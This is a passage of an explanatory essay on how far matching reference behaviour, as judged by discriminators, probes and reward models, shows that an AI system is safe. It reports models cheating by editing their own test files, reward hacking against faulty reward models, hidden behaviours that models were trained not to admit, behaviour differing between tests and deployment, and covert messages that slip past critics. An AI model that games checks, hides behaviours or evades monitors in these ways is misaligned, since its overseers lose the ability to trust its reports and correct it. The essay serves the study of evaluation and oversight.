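The same paper also limits how much a model's behaviour can differ between testing and use. Let R record whether a conversation is a test or real, with equal probability, and let Z be everything the model can observe. The mutual information I(Z; R) measures how much Z reveals about R. Then

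TV(behaviour in tests, behaviour in use) ≤ √(2·I(Z; R))

If Z were a single clue that pointed to the right answer 55% of the time, the information would be about 0.005 and the limit would be 0.10. If Z gave no information, the limit would be zero. A developer can therefore make a test more informative by making it more like real use. But a limit of 0.10 is still far too high to rule out a failure that happens once in 1,000 times.

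### Broader tests

Testing more kinds of input can narrow the gap. Jones and colleagues, whose forecasts assume that test and future requests come from the same distribution, suggest using past requests from real users or running a small trial, then continuing to measure risk after release. Testing on real requests would probably have caught the problem with Welsh, since a few weeks of messages from the town would have contained thousands of examples. It would help less with people who change their requests in response to the model, or with uses that nobody has tried yet.

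Developers can also search for inputs that cause failures instead of waiting for users to send them. Srivastava proves that this doesn't help in the worst case. If a share s of all inputs triggers the failure, and those inputs are scattered at random, then m queries have at most an ms chance of finding one, even if the tester chooses each query after seeing the earlier answers. If one input in a million triggers the failure, 10,000 queries have at most a 1% chance of finding one. Real failures are seldom scattered at random. Someone who knows that a chatbot handles Welsh badly would try Cornish next, and rewording a harmful request often reveals a risk that the original wording didn't.

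Broader tests can't eliminate the third assumption, because some situations will always remain untested. They do make the remaining alternatives less plausible. A chatbot that behaves well in forty languages could still fail in the forty-first, but a developer has less reason to expect it to.

### Evidence from inside the model

Two models that give the same replies may compute them differently, so a developer with access to their internal activations may be able to tell them apart. Santos-Grueiro considers this the most natural way around the theorem, but doubts that current tools are good enough for firm guarantees.

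A common tool is a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's activations instead of its outputs. Srivastava shows that a probe that recognises the relevant internal state can make the risk in deployment much easier to estimate, but the developer needs examples from deployment and must know the probe's error rates. Measuring those rates requires examples with known answers, and the developer has none for a hidden failure.

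Like any other critic, a probe can miss a difference that is still there. In *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* (2026), Santos-Grueiro trained language models to make it hard for probes to tell from their activations whether a conversation was a test. This reduced the unwanted behaviour in all three kinds of failure studied, but in one of them the behaviour disappeared while probes could still identify the tests. Santos-Grueiro warns that a failed probe doesn't prove alignment, since the information may remain in a form that this kind of probe can't read.

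Practical results are mixed. In *AuditBench* (2026), researchers trained models to have a hidden behaviour and not to admit it, and an AI agent then tried to discover the behaviour with various tools. Tools that used internal activations raised the agent's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on one group of models and made almost no difference on another. The best tools that used only inputs and outputs did better.

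This ranking may not last, because a poor result for internal evidence may reflect a weakness in the tool used. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports a new tool that makes a model more honest by changing its activations. On two groups of *AuditBench* models, an agent found 83–91% of the hidden behaviours with this tool, 42–44% without any such tool, and 35–39% with the original version.

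The benefit of internal methods also depends on the behaviour. In *How to train your model organism* (2026), researchers gave medical models known biases and asked an agent to find them. All three internal methods helped with racial bias, but one lowered the agent's score on age bias by 0.21. For decision-making tasks, *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026) reports substantial bias that standard input-output testing often missed.

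Most of this evidence comes from behaviours that researchers planted, which serve as positive controls for the tools. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) cautions that success on planted behaviours may not carry over to those that arise naturally.

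## What the reference behaviour itself is worth

Suppose a developer had somehow ruled out every difference between a shop's chatbot and its staff, including differences in rare replies and on unusual questions. The chatbot would then be exactly as good as the staff. Whether that is good enough depends on more than the match, because the conclusion needs three separate claims:

1. The model's outputs match the reference.
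2. The reference is acceptable.
3. The reference would still be acceptable if it came from the model, in the model's situation.

A critic provides evidence only that model outputs match the reference behaviour. Its training data show what reference outputs look like, but not whether they are good.

Suppose 8% of staff replies give customers an out-of-date deadline for returns. A chatbot that matches the staff will also give the wrong deadline in 8% of its replies. If the developer corrects this, the chatbot will match the staff less closely, and the best possible critic can label every wrong deadline "reference", which gives it an advantage of 0.08 and an accuracy of 54%. A developer who relied on the critic alone would therefore keep the uncorrected chatbot.

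Even faultless reference behaviour may not be right for the model to copy. A shop assistant who writes "I've just phoned the warehouse" is usually telling the truth, but the same message is false if it comes from a chatbot that can't make phone calls. A critic that reads only the replies can't detect this, because the wording is identical.

The same behaviour can also cost more when a chatbot copies it at scale. A shop assistant who waives the returns deadline for customers with a sad story costs the shop very little. If a chatbot does the same, thousands of people may soon tell it the same story because they read online that it works.

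In the discussion of *Just Imitate Humans?*, a post about imitation as a route to safe AI, commenters worried that people, and therefore imitations of people, may not be safe in extreme or unusual circumstances. This weakens the argument that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, so an imitator would be safe, because no human has ever run as thousands of copies at once. Most people might behave decently even then, but we can't learn that from history.

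### Generative adversarial imitation learning

Imitation learning trains a system on an expert's demonstrations instead of a hand-written reward. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025) note in *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* that such a system is not generally meant to outperform the expert, and that it can learn a flawed expert's errors. Some methods therefore give the demonstrations less influence when they seem unreliable.

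The simplest method, behavioural cloning, trains the system to predict what the expert did in each recorded situation. But small mistakes can lead the system into situations missing from the recordings, where it makes bigger mistakes.

Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which Jonathan Ho and Stefano Ermon introduced in 2016, applies the idea of a GAN to a series of actions. Chirra, Teoh and colleagues (2025), in *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning*, describe the steps that GAIL and its successors share. For a self-driving car that learns from a human driver, they would be:

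1. Let the car drive in a simulator, and record each situation together with the car's action, such as "amber light, brake".
2. Train a discriminator to tell the human's situation–action pairs from the car's. For each pair, an ideal discriminator gives the ratio r between how often the pair occurs in the human's driving and how often it occurs in the car's.
3. Give the car a reward of log(1 + r) for each pair, and use reinforcement learning to make highly rewarded behaviour more common.
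4. Go back to the first step.

If "amber light, brake" makes up 4% of the human's pairs and 1% of the car's, r is 4 and the reward is 1.61. If "amber light, accelerate" makes up 1% of the human's pairs and 4% of the car's, r is 0.25 and the reward is 0.22. The car therefore learns to brake more often. Once all the frequencies match, the reward is log 2, or 0.69, for every pair, so it no longer favours one action over another.

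The discriminator sees only one pair at a time, but in theory this is enough. Chirra and colleagues cite a proof that each way of choosing actions produces a different distribution of pairs, so a car that matches the human's distribution also drives the way the human does.

GAIL's reward is never negative, so every extra second of driving adds to the total. The car might therefore learn to prolong a journey that the human would have ended. Fixed-length episodes, which Chirra and colleagues used for their simulated robots, avoid this problem.

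None of these steps checks whether the human drives well. If the human speeds through villages, speeding earns a high reward until the car does it just as often. In Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano makes the same point about a method that Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng published in 2004. A system trained with this method never outperforms the expert and reproduces every quirk of the expert's that a linear classifier can measure.

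### Discriminators as the only source of reward

With language models, the discriminator usually judges a whole answer instead of a single action. In *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Ye, Dong and colleagues trained a small model to imitate GPT-5-Chat in this way, and *Escaping the Verifier* did something similar with expert answers to reasoning problems. In both cases, the discriminator replaces a program that checks whether answers are correct. The model can therefore earn a reward for copying mistakes that the reference makes regularly, including GPT-5-Chat's.

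The reference can even be a model that the developer is trying to improve on. In *Latent Adversarial Regularization for Offline Preference Optimization* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a language model learns from pairs of answers, one of which people preferred. Two discriminators compare its internal activations with those of a frozen reference model, one on the preferred answers and the other on the rejected ones. This keeps the model from drifting too far from the reference. If both discriminators did no better than chance, that would at most suggest that the model still processes answers much as the reference model does, whether that is good or bad.

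### Adding a discriminator to a correctness check

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, use a discriminator alongside a separate check. An answer that fails the check earns nothing. An answer that passes earns D, the discriminator's estimate of the probability that it came from the reference:

reward = (1 if the answer passes, otherwise 0) × D

The discriminator trains only on model answers that passed, so it has to find differences other than correctness. To prevent forgetting, half of these answers are recent and the other half are a random sample of all passing answers so far. The discriminator stops training whenever its accuracy on the latest answers reaches 80%, so it doesn't become too strong for the model to learn from.

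Damani and colleagues tried this on three tasks:

| Task | Reference | Check | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing bugs in programs | Human fixes | The program passes its tests | 50% | 65% |
| Writing stories | Well-rated human stories from Reddit | An AI judge prefers the story to a human one | 2% | 22% |
| Arithmetic puzzles | Solutions by o4-mini, an OpenAI model | A test file that the model can edit | 20% | 60% |

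Success on the puzzles meant solving them, not just passing the editable test. A stronger AI judge than the one used in training gave the stories their final scores.

**Bug fixing.** A model trained only to pass the tests became about as accurate as one also trained with the discriminator, but it tended to rewrite programs from scratch despite instructions not to. The model trained with the discriminator made changes about as small as people's. A programmer reviewing the fix would probably prefer the smaller changes.

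A model trained with the discriminator alone also made small changes, but its accuracy didn't improve. The discriminator had learned what a human fix looks like but not how to tell whether a fix works. Bou and colleagues got a different result with multiplication, where a large enough critic could replace an exact checker. It may be easier for a critic to learn whether a product is right than whether a program will pass its tests.

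Training the discriminator only on passing answers also limits what its accuracy can show. Suppose 35% of a model's fixes fail, but those that pass are indistinguishable from human fixes. The discriminator would be at chance. If every human fix passes, a critic that saw all the fixes and could run the tests would have an advantage of 0.35. A developer who reports chance accuracy should therefore also report how many answers the check removed.

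When Damani and colleagues trained a model only to score well with the AI judge, more than half of its stories had an ominous tone, compared with 10% of the human ones. About 30% were overwritten, a fault almost absent from the human stories and the other models' stories. The discriminator kept the model's stories much closer to the human mix, though its win rate was slightly lower.

This discriminator read short descriptions of the stories' plot, style and tone, written by another language model, rather than the stories themselves. When Damani and colleagues gave it the full text, it relied heavily on length, and the stories' length swung wildly during training. The descriptions solved this problem but left out much of what makes a story good. The judge still preferred the human story 78% of the time, so the model had come closer to people's choice of tone and style but still didn't write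 nearly as well as they did.

The third task is a puzzle in which the model must reach a target number, such as 56, from a few others, such as 2, 29 and 54 (54/2 + 29 works). The model returns its solution together with the file that tests it, so it can cheat by changing the test. Models trained only to pass the test learned to cheat this way more than 96% of the time, even when Damani and colleagues penalised them for moving away from their starting point. With the discriminator, the cheating rate was 1%.

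The discriminator helped here because only about 10% of the reference solutions, which came from o4-mini, were cheats. If every answer is either honest or a cheat and the discriminator is ideal, its output for a model that always cheats is 0.1/(0.1 + 1), or 0.09. Cheating always passes the test, so that model's average reward is also 0.09. A model that is always honest and solves 60% of the puzzles gets 0.9/(0.9 + 1), or 0.47, for each one it solves, and averages 0.28.

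Multiplying the two parts of the reward is important because adding them would reward the cheating model more than the honest one. The cheating model would get 1 + 0.09 = 1.09, while the honest model would get only 0.6 + 0.47 = 1.07, even if its wrong answers looked as much like the reference as its right ones. In the experiment, adding the rewards worked worse on the puzzles but made little difference to bug fixing.

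The o4-mini solutions are also an example of a faulty reference. A model that matched them perfectly would cheat 10% of the time. An ideal discriminator would even reward cheating. If the model never cheated, cheating would occur only in the reference, so the discriminator would give any solution that cheated the highest possible score of 1. The trained model matched the reference imperfectly and cheated less as a result.

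Damani and colleagues suggest why the rate fell, but they don't explain why it fell so far below 10%. Cheating briefly became more common around the 30th training step, and the discriminator probably then learned to treat it as a sign that the model had written an answer. The random sample of old answers may have kept those cheats in the discriminator's training data long after the model stopped producing them. If so, the sample, which was meant to prevent forgetting, also helped keep the model from copying a fault. Damani and colleagues caution that their method won't always prevent cheating and that it depends on demonstrations that contain the desired behaviour.

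A discriminator can therefore supplement a correctness check by favouring qualities that the check doesn't measure, such as small edits, and by discouraging ways of passing the check that the reference seldom uses. Both are useful only if the reference is better than the model in those respects.

### Measuring indistinguishability for its own sake

Some studies test whether a model's writing can be told apart from people's, but not whether the writing is good. *2024 NIST GenAI (Pilot Study)* (Iyer, Seo and colleagues, 2025) describes one such study, a contest run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Six teams built generators that summarised about 25 news articles in at most 250 words. Eleven teams built discriminators that scored how likely each summary was to be AI-written.

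The main measure was the AUC, which here is the probability that a discriminator gives an AI summary a higher score than a human one. Iyer and colleagues count a generator as human-like if the AUC is around 0.5. They say the study does not address whether the summaries are factual. A generator could therefore meet this standard with summaries that invent a death toll, if they sound like a person's.

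The results also depended heavily on the discriminator. In the first round, one discriminator perfectly separated 40 GPT-4 summaries from 40 human ones (AUC 1.000), while another scored 0.37 on the same summaries. A third was close to chance on summaries by the older GPT-3.5 (AUC 0.48), but it gave nearly every summary, human or model-written, a score near zero. Such a discriminator would be near chance against almost any generator.

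In the last round, one discriminator had an AUC of exactly 0.5 on ten summaries from one team, while another had an AUC of 0.008. The study counts any AUC of 0.5 or less as a success for the generator, since the aim may be to deceive the discriminator. But reversing the second discriminator's scores would give an AUC of 0.992. A user would have to know in advance to reverse them, and ten summaries are a small sample. Still, a result this extreme is very unlikely to be luck, and it suggests that these summaries were easy to tell from human ones.

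The Turing test has a similar aim. A judge exchanges messages with a person and a machine and tries to decide which is which. Alan Turing's 1950 paper on the test includes a sample question, the sum of 34,957 and 70,764. The reply comes after about 30 seconds and is 100 too low. A machine that answered instantly and correctly would be more useful, but any judge could pick it out.

### Imitating someone with different abilities

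Christiano explains in Arbital's *Against mimicry* that imitation is appealing because a system that does only what its user would do won't plan to take over the world unless the user would. But most systems can't imitate a person exactly, and the closest imitation they can manage may be a bad one.

His example is a robot that learns to stack blocks by imitating a person. The person succeeds 95% of the time, in about three seconds, and knocks over the pile the other 5%. The robot needs ten seconds to stack the blocks, but it can knock them over just as the person does. People would want it to stack them slowly, but by many natural measures it imitates the person best if it knocks the blocks over every time.

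The formula for the optimal GAN discriminator shows why. The person never stacks slowly, so a slow success always gets a score of 0. If the robot knocks over the pile in a fraction f of its attempts, each failure gets

0.05 / (0.05 + f)

Even if the robot fails every time, this is 0.048, which is still more than zero. Training therefore pushes the robot towards failure.

The discriminator's accuracy at telling the robot from the person would not show whether the robot can do the job. Its best possible accuracy is 97.5% against a robot that always fails, and also 97.5% against one that stacks slowly but succeeds 95% of the time, as often as the person does.

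The developer could instead show the discriminator only a photograph of the blocks at the end. Slow and fast successes would then look the same, and the robot could match the person by succeeding 95% of the time. But the discriminator would also fail to detect that a robot had knocked over a vase on the way. The discriminator can't determine which differences from the person are harmless, so the developer has to decide.

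Christiano gives a second example in *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*. An expert at a video game sometimes collects a star, which the learner can't do. The discriminator learns that whoever collects a star is human, so the learner spends its time trying to get stars and scores very few points. It might have scored as many points as the expert by playing its own way.

### Demonstrations that are easier to copy

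Christiano proposes a remedy in Arbital's *Mimicry and meeting halfway*. The AI and the person each try to behave like the other, but the person must always complete the task. The video game expert would stop collecting stars, and the person in the block example would stack the blocks more slowly. The discriminator gives feedback to both sides, and training continues until it can't tell them apart or one side can't improve.

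The design makes a critic at chance more informative because the person always succeeds. If the critic can tell success from failure, it can identify an AI that fails. So if it can't tell the AI from the person, the AI must be succeeding too. This reasoning is valid, but it needs evidence that the critic would detect a failure. A developer could test this by planting some failures.

The method can teach a model only what the model and its demonstrator can do in the same way. Christiano gives the example of a person who can only walk and an AI that can only crawl. Both can cross a room, but neither can move like the other, so the method can't teach the AI to move at all, whereas an ordinary reward for reaching the far wall would have worked.

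### How capable the critic must be

Christiano asks that the discriminator be able to tell success from failure, and notes that in GAN experiments the generator and discriminator had to stay roughly equal in strength. He doesn't say that the discriminator must be more capable than the model. For some tasks, such as Sudoku, it could be much weaker, because checking a solution is far easier than finding one.

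Some tasks are harder to check than to do. A model asked to paint an original picture could copy an obscure one and change a few details. To catch this, a critic may have to compare the result with every picture the model could have seen, even though the model needed only one. The critic might need a better memory than the model, or access to the model's training data.

Arbital gives a harder case in its discussion of human imitators. People send in photographs of drawings of cats. The imitator does too, but its photographs contain hidden messages that the critic can't detect. If the messages are well encrypted, the photographs look harmless to anyone without the key, and even a critic much more capable than the imitator may miss the messages.

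A more capable reference can also be harder to check. Christiano points out that imitation needn't stop at human ability, because the people giving demonstrations can use AI assistants. An engineer might design a bridge with the help of a hundred assistants, and a new model could learn to produce such designs alone. But the engineer may not be able to check everything the assistants contributed. If one of them regularly underestimates the wind load and the engineer misses it, the error becomes part of the reference, and a critic will reward the new model for reproducing it.

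## Learned reward models

A discriminator rewards a model for copying the reference, including its mistakes. A reward model can in principle avoid this, because it learns which answers people prefer, regardless of who wrote them. It can still stop distinguishing a model's outputs from reference behaviour, but this means something different from a discriminator performing at chance.

### Training on pairs of answers

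Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the usual procedure:

1. Fine-tune a language model on example answers.
2. Have it write two answers to each of many prompts, and ask people which they prefer.
3. Train a reward model to predict those choices.
4. Use reinforcement learning to raise the scores of the language model's answers, with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point.

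Step 3 normally uses the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that turns the difference between two scores into a probability. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers to the same prompt, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

The parcel company's reward model from the first section scored an apology with a tracking link at 2.1 and a request for patience at −0.4. The difference of 2.5 means the model predicts that people will prefer the apology 92% of the time. The training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the reply the person chose. The loss is 0.08 if the person chose the apology and 2.58 if they chose the request for patience. In the second case, training narrows the gap between the scores.

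This loss depends only on the difference between the scores of two answers to the same prompt. Adding 5 points to the score of every answer to one prompt doesn't change the loss, so scores for different prompts may not be comparable. A developer who compares a model's average score with the reference's should therefore use the same prompts for both.

In this procedure, both answers in a pair come from the same model, so the reward model can't learn to identify the source. A discriminator can use curly apostrophes to identify a chatbot, but a good reward model would ignore them. Even if the chatbot matched the staff exactly, the reward model, unlike an ideal discriminator, would still score some replies higher than others.

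People's preferences also don't always match what a company's principles require. Razeghi cites research showing that in many comparisons the stated principles conflict or don't settle the matter, so the annotator has to decide. The reward model learns those decisions too.

### Equal averages, near-ties and saturation

A reward model can stop distinguishing model outputs from reference outputs in several ways. The simplest is that it gives both sets the same average score.

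Another is a near-tie, in which two answers to the same prompt get almost the same score. With a gap of 0.1 points, the reward model predicts that people will prefer the higher-scoring answer only 52.5% of the time. This is correct if the answers are equally good. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), a set of tests for reward models, includes questions such as "Name a color of the rainbow", which has seven correct answers. A good reward model should score "red" and "green" about the same and any wrong answer clearly lower. If a reward model scores "red" and "brown" about the same, that is also a near-tie, but it results from a failure to distinguish a right answer from a wrong one.

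Scores can also saturate, or bunch at the top of the scale. *Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies checklist-based rewards, which score an answer by the weighted share of criteria it meets. Two answers that meet every criterion get the same maximum score, even if one is much better. In one of the paper's medical examples, two strong answers tied until its method added a criterion that the answer must say urgent imaging is needed, which only one of them did.

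### The same average with more harm

The difference between two average scores is

E_p[r(x)] − E_q[r(x)] = sum over x of (p(x) − q(x))·r(x)

where p is the reference distribution and q the model's. This has the same form as a critic's advantage, except that r is a single fixed function. Equal average scores therefore show much less than a small neural net distance, which covers a whole class of critics.

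Suppose a pharmacy compares its chatbot with its staff, using a reward model that correctly gives dangerous advice a very low score:

| Reply | Score | Staff | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and friendly | 2 | 50% | 65% |
| Correct but curt | 1 | 50% | 30% |
| Dangerous | −2 | 0% | 5% |

The staff's average is 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5. The chatbot's is 0.65 × 2 + 0.30 × 1 − 0.05 × 2, which is also 1.5. The chatbot's friendliness makes up for dangerous advice in one reply out of 20. The total variation distance is 0.20, so a critic trained to tell the two sources apart could reach 60% accuracy.

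Comparing replies in pairs would be even more misleading. If the pharmacy draws one reply from each source at random, the chatbot's reply scores higher 32.5% of the time, the staff's reply scores higher 20% of the time, and the rest are ties. If a tie counts as half a win, the chatbot wins 56% of the comparisons.

Comparing the whole distribution of scores would reveal this problem, since only the chatbot has scores of −2. But suppose the reward model mistakenly gives 2 points to dangerous advice that sounds friendly. A chatbot whose replies are 45% correct and friendly, 50% curt, and 5% dangerous but friendly would then have the same distribution of scores as the staff, and no analysis of the scores could reveal the danger.

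### What optimisation adds

In these examples the chatbot's faults are unrelated to the reward model. But training a model to get high scores favours any answer that the reward model overrates.

Under a penalty of strength τ, the best model multiplies each answer's starting probability by a factor proportional to exp(r/τ). *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that the reward model is trained on the starting model's answers but has to be accurate on the reweighted ones, which may be quite different.

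Suppose one answer in 10,000 has a feature that the reward model wrongly values at 5 points, and all other answers score the same. Before training, this error raises the average score by 0.0005 points, and a test on 1,000 answers would probably miss it. After training, answers with this feature make up 1.5% of the model's outputs if τ is 1, and 69% if τ is 0.5.

*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to answers with apologies. The language model trained against it apologised more and more, until training collapsed. Answer length is another common weakness. In *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a model trained against a 7-billion-parameter reward model raised its scores largely by writing longer answers, while answer lengths stayed much more stable with a 72-billion-parameter reward model.

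Optimisation can also favour wrong answers when right ones score higher on average. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) analyses a simple alternative to reinforcement learning called best-of-N, in which a model writes N answers and keeps the one with the highest score. Suppose correct answers have normally distributed scores with mean μ_c and standard deviation σ_c, and wrong answers have mean μ_w and standard deviation σ_w. If μ_c is larger than μ_w but σ_w is larger than σ_c, accuracy first rises with N and later falls. The highest-scoring wrong answer catches up with the highest-scoring correct one at roughly

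N = exp( (μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²) )

For example, if correct answers have a mean score of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, and wrong answers have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.3, a random correct answer beats a random wrong one 73% of the time. The reward model looks useful by that measure, but the formula gives an N of about 260, so someone who picks the best of several thousand answers will probably get a wrong one.

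Training against a reward model keeps raising the model's average score even after it reaches the reference's average. By contrast, a GAN generator that matches the reference gets no training signal to change. If the two average scores are equal at the end of reward-model training, this may only reflect when the developer stopped.

### The 2022 scaling results

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how this kind of training goes wrong. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models on its choices, then trained language models against the proxies. The gold score rose at first, but with enough optimisation it fell while the proxy score kept rising, an effect called over-optimisation.

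For reinforcement learning, the gain in gold score followed the formula

R(d) = d(α − β·log d)

where d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the trained model and its starting point. The constants α and β depend on the proxy's size and its training data. The gain peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1). With α = 1 and β = 0.4, it reaches 1.8 at a divergence of 20 and is back to zero at 148. Whatever the constants, the whole gain disappears at about 7.4 times the divergence at which it peaked.

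Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that overoptimization also occurs in methods such as DPO, which learn from preferences without a separate reward model, and that the same formula describes it.

### How much the preference data can support

The 2022 study didn't find a clear rule for how the achievable gain depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their theoretical model, the true quality of answers is normally distributed with standard deviation σ. They prove that if a reward model learns from M comparisons, and the trained model's divergence from its starting point is at most K, the gain in true quality is at most

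σ·√(2·min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, further optimisation can't raise this limit, and it risks exploiting the reward model's errors. More data help slowly. When M is large, squaring the number of comparisons raises the limit by only about 41%.

Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each reward model, they found the value of N, up to 8,192, at which best-of-N gave the highest gold score. For their smallest reward model, this peak gain followed the square root of log M closely (R² = 0.992), although a fit to log M itself was almost as good (0.990). They haven't tested the rule with human preferences or reinforcement learning.

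### Errors among the best answers

Two reward models can make the same number of mistakes and still affect training very differently. To explain why, Zhang and colleagues assume that the true quality of the starting answers is spread evenly between 0 and 1, then work out what happens when the reward model ranks some of those answers in reverse order.

The table applies their formula to two faulty reward models, one that reverses the order of the worse half of answers and one that reverses the better half. Each ranks 75% of random pairs correctly. The entries show the average true quality after training, compared with 0.50 before training.

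| Reward model | Divergence 0.65 | Divergence 1.3 | Divergence 2.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No errors | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| Worse half reversed | 0.79 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| Better half reversed | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.52 |

A reward model's mistakes on the worse answers hardly matter, because training soon makes those answers rare, but its mistakes on the better answers produce the same rise and fall that the 2022 study found.

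Near-ties and saturation are therefore more worrying among the best answers. Zhang and colleagues treated GPT-4.1's preferences as the true ones and counted ties as errors. Their original checklists identified the better answer in 66% of pairs from a weaker model but only 40% of pairs from a stronger one. Refining the checklists by comparing excellent answers raised the second figure to between 48% and 49%. Models trained with the original checklists improved early and then rapidly got worse, while those trained with the refined ones kept their gains much longer.

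### Accuracy on the model's own outputs

Developers usually test a reward model on a fixed collection of answer pairs, many of them written by other models. During training, the reward model scores only what the model being trained writes. Razeghi adds that a fixed collection can't show how often a model would choose to ask a clarifying question instead of answering.

In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on different mixtures of pairs of responses. Some pairs came from the language model they were about to train, and the rest came from UltraFeedback, a standard dataset. A larger reward model supplied the preferences they treated as true.

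| Pairs from the language model itself | Accuracy on its outputs | Accuracy on UltraFeedback | Reward variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 66.0% | 63.0% | 0.630 |
| 50% | 64.0% | 75.8% | 0.555 |
| 0% | 58.7% | 76.2% | 0.314 |

A developer who relied on UltraFeedback would choose the reward model in the last row, which was the least accurate on the outputs it would have to score. Razin and colleagues found that reward models like this one worked poorly for training and tended to cause over-optimisation.

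*CriticHack* (2026) reports a related problem in robotics. A reward model that judges robots from images made errors that its overall results hid, and these errors occurred in exactly the cases that optimisation made more common.

### Benchmark scores and usefulness in training

Reward-model benchmarks predict best-of-N results fairly well. Malik and colleagues used each of 113 reward models to choose the best of 16 answers on tasks such as mathematics and programming. The correlation between a reward model's *RewardBench 2* score and its results on these tasks was 0.87.

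Benchmark scores predict the results of reinforcement learning less well. Malik and colleagues also trained a language model against 17 reward models. Low-scoring reward models gave worse results, but most of those with scores between 49.8 and 68.5 did about equally well. The exceptions were reward models that were built from a different base model than the language model, or trained on a different kind of prompt than the reinforcement learning used. Some of these had top benchmark scores but barely improved the language model.

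Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, found that among the best reward models, higher scores on the original RewardBench correlated with worse results after training. *R-Align* (2026) describes a case in which two reward models with similar scores on three benchmarks each trained a copy of the same language model. The reward rose steadily for both, but one copy improved while the other got much worse at general questions, science, programming and following instructions.

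Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, argue that benchmarks count too many mistakes as equally harmful. If a reward model ranks a bad answer above a good one but scores both below the language model's current average reward, training will usually make neither more common. They devised a measure of accuracy that ignores such mistakes and tested it with 13 reward models and four language models. It usually predicted the improvement from training better than ordinary accuracy did, but the correlations stayed below 0.4 and some were negative.

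### Reward variance

Reward variance measures how much a reward model's scores vary across a particular language model's answers to the same prompt. It equals half the average squared difference between the scores of two random answers. If nearly all the answers score the same, reinforcement learning has almost no signal about which to make more common.

Razin and colleagues prove that, other things being equal, the time needed to improve a model by a fixed amount is at least proportional to the reward variance raised to the power −1/3. Reducing the variance by a factor of 1,000 therefore raises this minimum time tenfold. Even a reward model that ranks every pair correctly can have low variance, because the gaps between its scores can be tiny.

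One experiment used a reward model made by compressing the true reward's scores without changing their order. This model was 100% accurate, but its variance was 0.111, compared with 0.256 for the true reward. The language model improved much more slowly with it than with the less accurate reward models. In the first few passes through the data, some imperfect reward models did better than the true reward, but with longer training their gains levelled off sooner and could reverse.

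Variance alone isn't enough either. The publicly available reward model RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance for every language model Razin and colleagues tested. Training with it produced the largest rise in its own scores, but true quality didn't rise to match because the reward model was inaccurate. Variance also depends on the language model, so the same reward model can improve one language model a lot and another hardly at all.

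When the reward levels off and a model's answers all score about the same, the model may have learned all it can, or the reward model may be unable to separate good answers from mediocre ones. To find out which, the developer can check whether the reward model gives clearly higher scores to answers that people consider much better.

Progress can stall even when the reward is exactly right. In a simulation, Shang and colleagues gave the best answer a reward of 1, a mediocre one 0.8 and all others −1. When the mediocre answer was much more common at the start, the model learned to give it almost every time and kept doing so for a long time. When they introduced an error by changing the mediocre answer's reward to −1, the model went straight to the best answer.

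### Retraining on new outputs

Developers can keep a reward model up to date by repeating the whole procedure, much as GAN training keeps updating the discriminator. They collect new pairs of answers from the latest model, ask people to choose between them, retrain the reward model and train the language model again.

Retraining the reward model on new pairs of outputs can repair errors that training the language model has exposed. If the language model has begun to apologise in every answer, the new pairs will contain many apologies, and people's choices will show that they add nothing. But each new pair needs a human judgement, whereas a discriminator's labels don't, since the developer knows where each output came from. Retraining is meant to keep the reward model accurate as the language model is trained towards higher scores, and it doesn't pull the language model towards the reference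 behaviour.

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested four rounds of this procedure with small models and a gold reward model in place of people. After one round, the gold score collapsed once the divergence passed about 200, and it fell below zero. After four rounds, it stayed positive even at high divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores had narrowed. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained in every version.

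Keeping all the old pairs worked better than using only the latest ones, much as saved outputs help a GAN discriminator retain what it learned earlier. Part of the benefit probably came from having more data, because a fixed-size mixture of old and new pairs did only slightly better than the latest pairs alone. Wolf and colleagues also got the most reliable results when they restarted the language model from its original version in each round. When they continued from a model that had already over-optimised, a better reward model often couldn't correct the problem.

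Ackermann and colleagues tried to get some of the same benefit without new human labels. Their method retrains the reward model on the old pairs but gives more weight to answers that the current language model is more likely to write. After a one-billion-parameter model was trained this way to summarise posts, the gold reward model rated its summaries above the reference summaries 74% of the time, compared with 63% after ordinary training. The advantage remained when GPT-4.1 nano provided both the training labels and the final judgements.

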